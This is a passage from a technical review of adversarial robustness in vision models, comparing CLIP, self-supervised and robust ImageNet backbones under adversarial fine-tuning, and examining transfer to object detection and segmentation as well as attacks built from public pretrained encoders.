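CLIP learned almost nothing about cars or aircraft with a fixed budget, but with the schedule it became the most robust model on Cars. Compared with the robust backbone at a fixed budget, which is that backbone's better setting, CLIP with the schedule was almost six points ahead on Cars, 11 behind on Aircraft and 14 behind on Caltech256. When both backbones followed the schedule, CLIP was ten points ahead on Cars and about level on Aircraft, but still 14 points behind on Caltech256.

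The CLIP transformer shows the same pattern. With the schedule, it reached 58.6% robust accuracy on Cars, compared with 49.3% for the robust ViT at a fixed budget, but it trailed the robust ViT by 9 points on Aircraft (33.9% versus 43.3%) and by 11 on Caltech256 (46.6% versus 57.7%).

None of these models was tested with AutoAttack, which limits the comparisons. All the Cars and Aircraft accuracies are multiples of 0.1, which suggests that the test sets had 1,000 images and that each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The ten-point lead on Cars is well outside that error, but the one-point difference on Aircraft is within it.

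#### The fine-tuning recipe

A fixed budget hurt CLIP backbones more than most standard supervised ones. The averages below show clean and robust accuracy across the five datasets that Ngnawé and colleagues used.

| Backbone | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |

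Every standard supervised backbone had higher robust accuracy than both CLIP backbones at a fixed budget of 4/255. With the schedule, CLIP ConvNeXt had the highest average robust accuracy of the six non-robust backbones at both budgets.

Hua and colleagues used a fixed budget of 8/255. In the closest experiment by Ngnawé and colleagues, on Caltech256 with the same budget, the CLIP transformer had 7.3% robust accuracy and the standard one had 19.5%. With the schedule, CLIP did better, at 33.7% against 26.9%. So Hua and colleagues' finding that CLIP is no better than standard ImageNet pretraining probably depends on the training recipe. Their other finding, that a robust ImageNet backbone beats CLIP on Caltech256, held for both architectures with the schedule at 4/255.

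CLIP can also work without a schedule. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* kept the budget fixed at 4/255, and its CLIP ConvNeXt still scored 19.40 with TRADES. If that model had failed completely on both Cars and Aircraft, it would have needed 97% average accuracy on the other four datasets, including under attack. It must therefore have learned at least one of these two tasks, whereas the fixed-budget CLIP models of Ngnawé and colleagues failed on both. The benchmark's longer search for settings, its separate learning rates or the TRADES loss may have had an effect similar to the schedule's.

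#### The architecture

In the scheduled results, averaged over five datasets at 4/255, CLIP beat the standard supervised backbone by 16 points of robust accuracy for ViT but only three for ConvNeXt. These results don't support the suggestion in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* that earlier work undervalued CLIP because it tested transformers, and that the large benefit appears in convolutional networks.

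CLIP's larger gain for the ViT may simply reflect a weaker baseline, however, because the standard ViT was trained only on ImageNet-1k, while the standard ConvNeXt was also trained on ImageNet-22k. In absolute terms, the CLIP ConvNeXt was more robust than the CLIP ViT on every dataset, so a developer choosing between the two has good reason to prefer the ConvNeXt.

#### What the pretraining images show

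The subject of the downstream task may explain the remaining differences. ImageNet-1k has only broad categories for cars and aircraft, such as sports car or airliner. Web captions often name the exact model of car or aircraft, so CLIP pretraining rewards features that distinguish one model from another. ImageNet-1k does include many dog breeds and bird species, and its general object categories resemble those of Caltech256.

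The scheduled ConvNeXt results fit this explanation. CLIP was 16 points more robust than the standard backbone on Cars and 13 points more robust on Aircraft. It was nine points less robust on Caltech256 and three points less robust on birds, and the two were about equal on dogs. For ViT, CLIP was more robust on all five datasets, with the largest differences again on Cars and Aircraft.

Some downstream test photographs could also be among the billions of web images used for pretraining. That would raise CLIP's scores on those tests, but the gain wouldn't carry over to a developer's private images. No experiment here tests either explanation directly. A useful one would be to remove near-duplicates of the test photographs and all captions that name car models from the web data, pretrain CLIP again, and repeat the Cars comparison.

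### Adversarial training without labels

All the self-supervised backbones so far were pretrained without adversarial perturbations, so their disadvantage against a robust backbone might come from the missing perturbations rather than the missing labels. To separate the two effects, researchers need adversarial training that doesn't use labels.

In contrastive learning, the network computes an output for one view v of an image and compares it with the outputs for another view v⁺ of the same image and for views u₁, u₂, … of other images. If s is the similarity between two outputs and τ is a constant called the temperature, a typical loss is

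$$\ell(v,v^{+})=-\log\frac{e^{s(v,v^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(v,v^{+})/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(v,u_k)/\tau}}$$

The loss is small when the two views of one image are much more similar to each other than to anything else. Adversarial contrastive learning adds the same inner search as supervised adversarial training, but the attacker raises this loss instead of the loss on a class label:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(v+\delta,\,v^{+})\Big]$$

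Suppose τ is 0.5, the matching view has similarity 0.9, and a single unrelated image has similarity 0.1. The loss is 0.18. If a perturbation lowers the first similarity to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.80, because the perturbed view is now more similar to the unrelated image than to its matching view. Training then changes the weights to correct this.

Çağatan and colleagues list ACL, RoCL and CLAE as earlier methods of this kind. ACL also keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and perturbed images. The loss in these methods treats every other image in the batch as different, even if it shows the same kind of object, so the network wastes some of its training on separating, for example, two photographs of the same dog breed. Çağatan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such false negatives make contrastive models more vulnerable.

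Adversarial training can also use older self-supervised tasks. In rotation prediction, for example, the network predicts how far an image has been turned, while an attacker perturbs the image to cause a wrong answer. According to Çağatan and colleagues, Chen and others built such tasks in 2020 and showed that robust fine-tuning of models pretrained on them gave notably more robust models than standard adversarial training. That result shows a benefit from pretraining, but it does not show that pretraining without labels can match adversarial pretraining with labels.

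The natural adversarial version of masked image modelling lets the attacker perturb the visible patches and trains the network to reconstruct the clean hidden ones. It is less clear that this would protect a classifier, because a network can reconstruct colours and textures reliably while the features that separate two similar classes remain easy to change. None of the comparisons of CLIP, MAE and robust backbones above includes a network trained this way.

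### Copying clean features under attack

DeACL, another method in the review, splits the work into two stages. It takes an ordinary self-supervised network as a teacher and trains a second network to reproduce the teacher's features even when an attacker perturbs the input. In its simplest form, with teacher features g_T and student features g, this kind of training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g_T(x_i)\|_2^2$$

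This objective limits how far an attacker can move the features, which is what the margin argument for frozen backbones requires. Suppose that training keeps the student within a distance r of the teacher's clean features for every allowed perturbation, including none at all. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;\|g(x+\delta)-g_T(x)\|+\|g(x)-g_T(x)\|\;\le\;2r$$

If r is 0.5, an attacker can move the student's features by at most 1, which would be too little to change the prediction in the earlier two-class example.

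The teacher is necessary because stable features are not enough. A network that gives every image the same features has zero sensitivity but can't classify anything. Matching a good teacher keeps the features informative, while training against the attack makes them stable. In practice the two goals conflict, because some of the teacher's features are fragile and no student can reproduce them reliably under attack. The guarantee also applies only to images on which r is small, so it can fail on downstream images unlike those used in pretraining, as it did for supervised robust backbones.

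Labels are therefore unnecessary in principle, but Çağatan and colleagues report that adversarial self-supervised training still doesn't match supervised adversarial training. They cite one study that attributes the gap to strong data augmentation and gets comparable results by adjusting the augmentation strength during training. Most of the experiments used small datasets such as CIFAR-10, because contrastive learning is already slow at ImageNet scale and each attack step adds another pass through the network. Çağatan and colleagues also cite a version of ACL that selects a useful subset of the images to make training on ImageNet practical.

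Good results on CIFAR don't establish that an adversarially self-supervised backbone could replace a robust ImageNet one. All five robust backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* had supervised adversarial pretraining, and neither Hua and colleagues nor Ngnawé and colleagues tested an adversarially self-supervised one. A fair test would pretrain the same architecture on ImageNet-1k with each method, using the same perturbation budget and compute, then fine-tune both networks with equal hyperparameter tuning. It should also compare the adversarially self-supervised network with an ordinary supervised backbone fine-tuned with a gradually increasing perturbation budget, which is now a much stronger baseline than it was when adversarial self-supervised methods appeared.

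### Adversarially trained CLIP

Image-text models offer another way to get robust features without a fixed list of classes. Three methods start from a pretrained CLIP model and continue training its image encoder on perturbed images. They differ in the target the encoder is trained to match.

| Method | What a perturbed image has to match | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | The text for its class name, chosen from all the class names | Yes |
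| FARE | The original CLIP encoder's features for the clean image | No |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | Its own caption, chosen from the captions in the batch | No, but captions |

TeCoA is close to supervised robust pretraining, except that text vectors replace the learned final layer. FARE uses the teacher-student objective from the previous part, with CLIP as the teacher. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* keeps CLIP's own contrastive loss. Unlike these three, ΔCLIP used adversarial training from the start of pretraining.

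Researchers usually test these models by zero-shot classification. With t_j as the text encoder's vector for class name j and g(x) as the image features, the prediction is

$$\text{prediction}(x)=\arg\max_j\; t_j\cdot g(x)$$

A zero-shot classifier is mathematically a frozen backbone with a linear final layer whose weights come from text instead of training, so the margin argument applies to it. Good zero-shot robustness therefore suggests that linear probing may also be robust on similar images. It is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, which changes the features and can erase their robustness.

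Low zero-shot robustness also doesn't reliably predict low robustness after fine-tuning. Ordinary CLIP models have very little zero-shot robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, yet an ordinary CLIP ConvNeXt became the most robust of the models on Cars after scheduled adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarially trained CLIP would start fine-tuning with an obvious advantage, but the ordinary version might catch up within 50 epochs.

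ΔCLIP's robustness on ImageNet can be compared only roughly with that of supervised, adversarially trained models, because the networks differ in size, data and training, and the tests used different attacks. ΔCLIP reached 60.0% zero-shot robust accuracy at 4/255. Singh and colleagues, who trained adversarially with ImageNet labels, reached 56.3% with ConvNeXt-B and 57.7% with the larger ConvNeXt-L. AdvXL, which trained a ViT-H/14 on both ImageNet and the same web collection as ΔCLIP, reached 68.2%. These results show that image-text training can produce strong robustness without ImageNet labels, but not which method is more efficient.

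Neither *A Guide to Robust Generalization* nor the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues included an adversarially trained CLIP backbone, which would be the more relevant comparison for a developer. The closest evidence comes from *Double Visual Defense*, where adversarial training of a question-answering system succeeded only when it started from ΔCLIP. Comparing four versions of one architecture (ordinary CLIP, adversarially trained CLIP, standard ImageNet and robust ImageNet) on Cars, Aircraft and Caltech256 would show whether the benefits of web-scale data and adversarial pretraining are additive or mostly overlap.

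## How do the task and the attack change the answer?

How much robust pretraining helps depends heavily on the task and the attack. A frozen robust backbone can lose its advantage when the attack exceeds the perturbation budget used in pretraining, or when the downstream images don't look like ImageNet photographs. Robust backbones also help in object detection and segmentation if the fine-tuning is adversarial. Robustness to one kind of perturbation poorly predicts robustness to another.

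### Attacks stronger than the pretraining budget

Hua and colleagues used a robust Swin-B pretrained with perturbations of up to 4/255 and fine-tuned it with perturbations of up to 8/255. They tested the fine-tuned models on Stanford Dogs with AutoAttack at both limits. The table shows robust accuracy for models whose final layer started from random weights, with ten-step PGD results for comparison.

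| What the fine-tuning trains | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Share kept | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 42.5% | 20.1% | 47% | 24.8% |
| Adapters | 68.5% | 36.3% | 53% | 42.2% |
| LoRA | 63.3% | 32.4% | 51% | 39.2% |
| Biases | 67.3% | 35.9% | 53% | 42.8% |
| Prompts | 67.3% | 34.4% | 51% | 43.1% |
| Final layer only | 73.5% | 30.9% | 42% | 45.5% |

Under AutoAttack, linear probing was the most robust method at 4/255 but second to last at 8/255. Hua and colleagues conjecture that the backbone lacks robustness at 8/255 because its pretraining used perturbations only up to 4/255. This would affect linear probing most, since it gets most of its robustness from the backbone.

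The margin argument shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the prediction holds if an attack moves the features by at most 1. Suppose that is the furthest an attack at 4/255 can move them. If the movement grows in proportion to the budget, an attack at 8/255 moves the features by up to 2, and the margin of 3 could fall by 4, enough to change the prediction. It could fall further, because pretraining never penalised how the features respond to attacks larger than 4/255. Training only the final layer at 8/255 can't reduce this movement, but methods that change the features can.

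However, the mismatch explains only part of the drop. Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B that they had trained at 4/255 on ImageNet itself. Its accuracy was 75.9% on clean images, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Accuracy fell a little faster with each step but did not collapse suddenly past the training budget. When they trained a network of the same design for another 25 epochs at 8/255, its accuracy at 8/255 reached only 33.2%, and its clean accuracy fell to 71.7%. Most of the loss between 4/255 and 8/255 therefore seems to come from the harder attack, although longer training at 8/255 might recover more. An XCiT-L transformer that another group had trained at 8/255 from the start reached 28.7% at 8/255, below the 30.4% of the ConvNeXt-B trained only at 4/255.

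The choice of attack also changes how the methods rank. At 8/255, linear probing ranked first of the six methods under PGD but fifth under AutoAttack. It scored 14.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the other methods scored 5 to 9 points lower. One possible reason for the larger drop is the probe's learning rate. Hua and colleagues trained the probe on Stanford Dogs with a base rate of 1, which was 2,000 times the rate they chose for full fine-tuning. Such a high rate can produce very large logits, which weaken PGD. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack would test this.

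Linear probing also loses its lead on Caltech256, where it ranked first under PGD at 8/255. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it reached 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for adapters. The difference is small, but 4/255 is the budget at which a frozen backbone should do best.

With full adversarial fine-tuning, the pretraining budget matters much less. In the AutoLoRa experiments, which used 8/255 for both fine-tuning and testing, raising the pretraining budget from 4/255 to 8/255 added at most two points of robust accuracy.

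### How closely the task resembles ImageNet

Hua and colleagues wanted to predict when linear probing would beat full fine-tuning from a robust backbone. They defined two relative differences, where LP stands for linear probing and FT for full fine-tuning:

$$\text{transferred accuracy}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{clean}})}{\mathrm{acc}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{clean}})}$$

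$$\text{transferred robustness}=\frac{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{LP}_{\text{adv}})-\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adv}})}{\mathrm{rob}(\mathrm{FT}_{\text{adv}})}$$

The first compares clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, and the second compares robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. A positive value means that the frozen backbone did better. For example, the Swin-B on CIFAR-10 had 37.3% robust accuracy with linear probing and 59.1% with full fine-tuning, so its transferred robustness is (37.3 − 59.1)/59.1, or −37%. The same calculation for the other published results gives:

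| Dataset and backbone | Transferred accuracy | Transferred robustness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Swin | −8% | −37% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | −8% | −31% |
| Caltech256, Swin | −3% | +11% |
| Caltech256, ViT | +4% | +31% |

Both measures reflect how much better frozen ImageNet features suit Caltech256 than CIFAR-10's enlarged thumbnails.

Across 51 models with different training settings on five datasets, the correlation between the two measures was 0.896. This overstates the evidence, because Hua and colleagues paired every full fine-tuning run on a dataset with every linear probing run. On CIFAR-10, five runs of one kind and six of the other gave 30 data points, which are far from independent. Each point also uses the same settings for the clean and adversarial versions of a run. A poor learning rate for full fine-tuning therefore lowers both denominators and raises both measures, even if the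 task is nothing like ImageNet. The correlation still suggests that a developer could first compare clean linear probing with clean full fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than adversarial training, and try adversarial linear probing if the two have similar accuracy.

Adversarial linear probing can be less robust than full fine-tuning even when the downstream task resembles part of ImageNet. ImageNet contains many bird species, but on the bird dataset CUB200, adversarial linear probing reached 24.6% robust accuracy, compared with 31.6% for full fine-tuning. Their clean accuracies differed by only one percentage point.

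Stanford Dogs gives the strongest result for linear probing, a transferred robustness of +83% under PGD, but it is a poor test of transfer because its photographs and breed labels come from ImageNet. A robust ImageNet backbone may have already trained on adversarially perturbed versions of many of the test photographs, labeled with the correct breed. Hua and colleagues used the official split and do not mention removing shared images.

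The scores are consistent with such an overlap. The frozen Swin-B classified 91.6% of clean dog photographs correctly, while the adversarially trained Swin-B networks listed by Singh and colleagues reach 75% to 76% on ImageNet's validation images. Dogs has 120 classes and ImageNet 1,000, so the comparison doesn't prove that the network memorised the photographs. But overlap would favour any method that keeps the backbone frozen, and would especially inflate the 73.5% at 4/255. It could also strengthen the correlation, since Dogs has by far the highest transferred robustness of the five datasets. Caltech256 is better evidence, and linear probing has a much smaller advantage there.

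### Perturbations that training did not include

Adversarial fine-tuning normally prepares a network for ℓ∞ attacks alone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* asks how evenly the result extends to other perturbations. For each dataset, it ranks the models separately in each of the benchmark's five test conditions (clean, corrupted and three attack norms), then calculates the rank correlation ρ between each pair. The mean absolute correlation is

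$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{5\times4}\sum_{l\neq k}|\rho_{lk}|$$

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the average over six datasets was 0.714 for robust backbones, the lowest of any pretraining regime. It was 0.783 for standard backbones pretrained on a single dataset and 0.845 for those pretrained on two in succession. The paper interprets a high value as a sign of uniform robustness.

However, the measure compares models with each other and does not show how much accuracy any one model loses when the attack changes. Suppose three models score 60%, 50% and 40% under ℓ∞ attacks, and 20%, 30% and 40% under ℓ1 attacks. The order is reversed, so ρ is −1, but taking the absolute value turns this into a perfect score of 1. Models that all score close to 50% in every condition could have a low value, because small random differences would determine their order.

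The robust group also has only ten models, from five backbones with two losses each. Its value ranges from 0.568 on Caltech101 to 0.877 on the satellite images. The gap between 0.714 and 0.783 is therefore not enough to show that robust pretraining protects less evenly.

Direct accuracy measurements are more informative. Singh and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet that were adversarially trained only in the ℓ∞ norm. Some have a ConvStem, a small stack of convolutions at the input.

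| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, radius 2 | ℓ1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older) | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

ℓ1 attacks are the hardest for all six networks. An ℓ∞ attack spreads small changes over the whole image. An ℓ1 attack of radius 75 could instead change 75 of the 150,528 values by the full range, which is about 64 times the largest single change seen in training.

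Networks with nearly equal ℓ∞ accuracy can differ greatly under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Adding a ConvStem to ConvNeXt-T raised ℓ∞ accuracy by less than one point but ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy by about ten points. ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points more accurate than ViT-B under ℓ∞ attacks but seven to nine points less accurate under the other two. Choosing a backbone by ℓ∞ accuracy alone could therefore lead to the wrong choice when the type of attack is unknown.

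The training recipe can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. For the plain ConvNeXt-T, heavy data augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 42.4% to 38.1% and ℓ1 accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%. Starting adversarial training from a standard ImageNet model instead of random weights had raised the same network's ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.9%. For a plain ViT-S, the same change in starting weights lowered ℓ1 accuracy by 2.5 points. All these figures are for backbones before downstream training, and fine-tuning could preserve or erase the differences.

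### Noise, blur and weather

Common corruptions degrade an image but are not designed to fool a particular network. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, applied 15 corruptions to test images and measured what percentage of its clean score each model lost. Two of their ResNet-50 backbones had gained robustness to corruptions on ImageNet from the data augmentation methods ANT and DeepAug+. They compared these with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size with no robustness training.

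With frozen backbones, much of the robustness carried over. In object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, noise reduced the ordinary ResNet's score by 36% and the DeepAug+ network's by 16%, while blur reduced them by 44% and 29%. Full fine-tuning on clean images gave mixed results. In detection and segmentation, both augmented ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one, but Swin-T lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet lost less than either augmented version.

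Yamada and Otani argue that fine-tuning can overwrite robust weights but can't remove robustness that comes from the architecture. That would explain Swin-T's results, but in detection and segmentation they trained Swin-T with different settings from the ResNets, so architecture may not be the only cause. They also conclude that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness to downstream tasks. They studied common corruptions, so this doesn't contradict the evidence that robust pretraining helps against adversarial attacks when fine-tuning is adversarial.

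The supplement to *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* shows that augmenting the images during fine-tuning can help on one task and hurt on another. On COCO, a method called PRIME made the detector worse on both clean images, where the score fell from 36.4 to 31.5, and corrupted images, where it fell from 28.3 to 24.8. The relative loss still shrank from 22.3% to 21.2%, because the clean score fell by a larger proportion. In segmentation on ADE20K, a set of scenes with 150 labelled classes, PRIME raised the score on corrupted images from 28.6 to 30.6 without lowering the clean score.

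A lower learning rate keeps the network closer to its starting weights, but this helped little. On COCO, cutting the rate to a quarter reduced the relative loss only from 22.3% to 21.8% and lowered the scores on both clean and corrupted images.

### Object detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. It usually combines a backbone pretrained on ImageNet with new layers, and an attacker can target the boxes, the class names or both. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) compared detectors that started from standard and robust backbones. They used PASCAL VOC, which has 16,551 training images in 20 categories, and attacked the detectors with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

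The scores below are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. All four detectors had adversarial training on the detection data.

| Detector and starting backbone | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
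| SSD, standard | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD, robust | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

With robust pretraining, Faster R-CNN gained about 11 points on clean images and 12 to 13 under attack. SSD, an older detector that works on smaller images, gained 3 to 7 points. With either kind of pretraining, switching between three versions of adversarial training for detectors changed scores by at most 3 points, so the choice of version mattered less than the change of recipe.

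But the recipe for the robust start also used the AdamW optimiser, a lower learning rate for the backbone and a faster form of adversarial training that uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. Li and colleagues report that this faster method takes about as much computation as ordinary training. The table gives the combined effect of all these changes, so it doesn't show how many points the robust backbone added by itself.

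Weak attacks had also made earlier detectors look more robust than they were, as they had with classifiers. AARD's developers had reported that their defence scored 41.5 under attack. The score fell to 0.7 when Li and colleagues had PGD take smaller steps within the same perturbation budget.

A better-controlled comparison exists for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) compares adversarial training from standard and robust ImageNet backbones, with the same number of attack steps and epochs for both. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a pixel map, always started from random weights. Starting from a robust backbone gave higher clean and robust accuracy for every combination of backbone and decoder tested, and the resulting models withstood attacks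 even at 8/255.

A robust ImageNet backbone can therefore help with tasks quite unlike the one it was trained on. But both studies appeared before Ngnawé and colleagues showed how much gradually increasing the perturbation budget can improve adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone. The gap between robust and standard backbones might be smaller with that method.

### Attacks built from the public backbone

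The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the finished model. But a company may keep its fine-tuned classifier private while the backbone is public. An attacker can then look for small perturbations that change the backbone's features a lot and may also fool models built on it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) says that such attacks can work even after fine-tuning. Ban and Dong (2022) published one that needs neither the pretraining data nor the downstream data.

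An attacker who has only the pretrained backbone knows less than one who has the finished model. If no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on a given image, then none built from the backbone can either. Robust pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning should therefore protect at least as well against this attacker as it did in the earlier tests, as long as those tests used a thorough attack. If the backbone is frozen, keeping the final layer secret adds little protection on its own, because the attacker can compute the exact features that the private model uses.

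The outcome of ordinary fine-tuning is harder to predict. Zhang, Sang and colleagues showed that perturbations built against a standard backbone also fool the fine-tuned model. A robust backbone gives an attacker fewer fragile features to exploit, and the attacker wouldn't know about any that appear during private fine-tuning. It could therefore offer more protection than its poor accuracy against a fully informed attacker suggests. But a perturbation strong enough to change robust features might also work unusually well on other networks.

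The defence by Lei and colleagues does not settle this, because none of the eleven pretraining methods they tested is adversarial, and ten use no labels. They adversarially fine-tune two public backbones pretrained by different methods, on the theory that an attacker will struggle to find a weakness both share. They then add a third network trained only on clean local images and use whichever part is most confident.

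The new defence is meant to avoid the usual loss of clean accuracy. An earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. With backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10, the new defence barely changed average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 93.6%, although accuracy fell by almost four points for one pretraining method. On photographs of house numbers, average clean accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6%. Much of that gain probably comes from the third network, which learns directly from the downstream images, because these are very different from the pretraining data.
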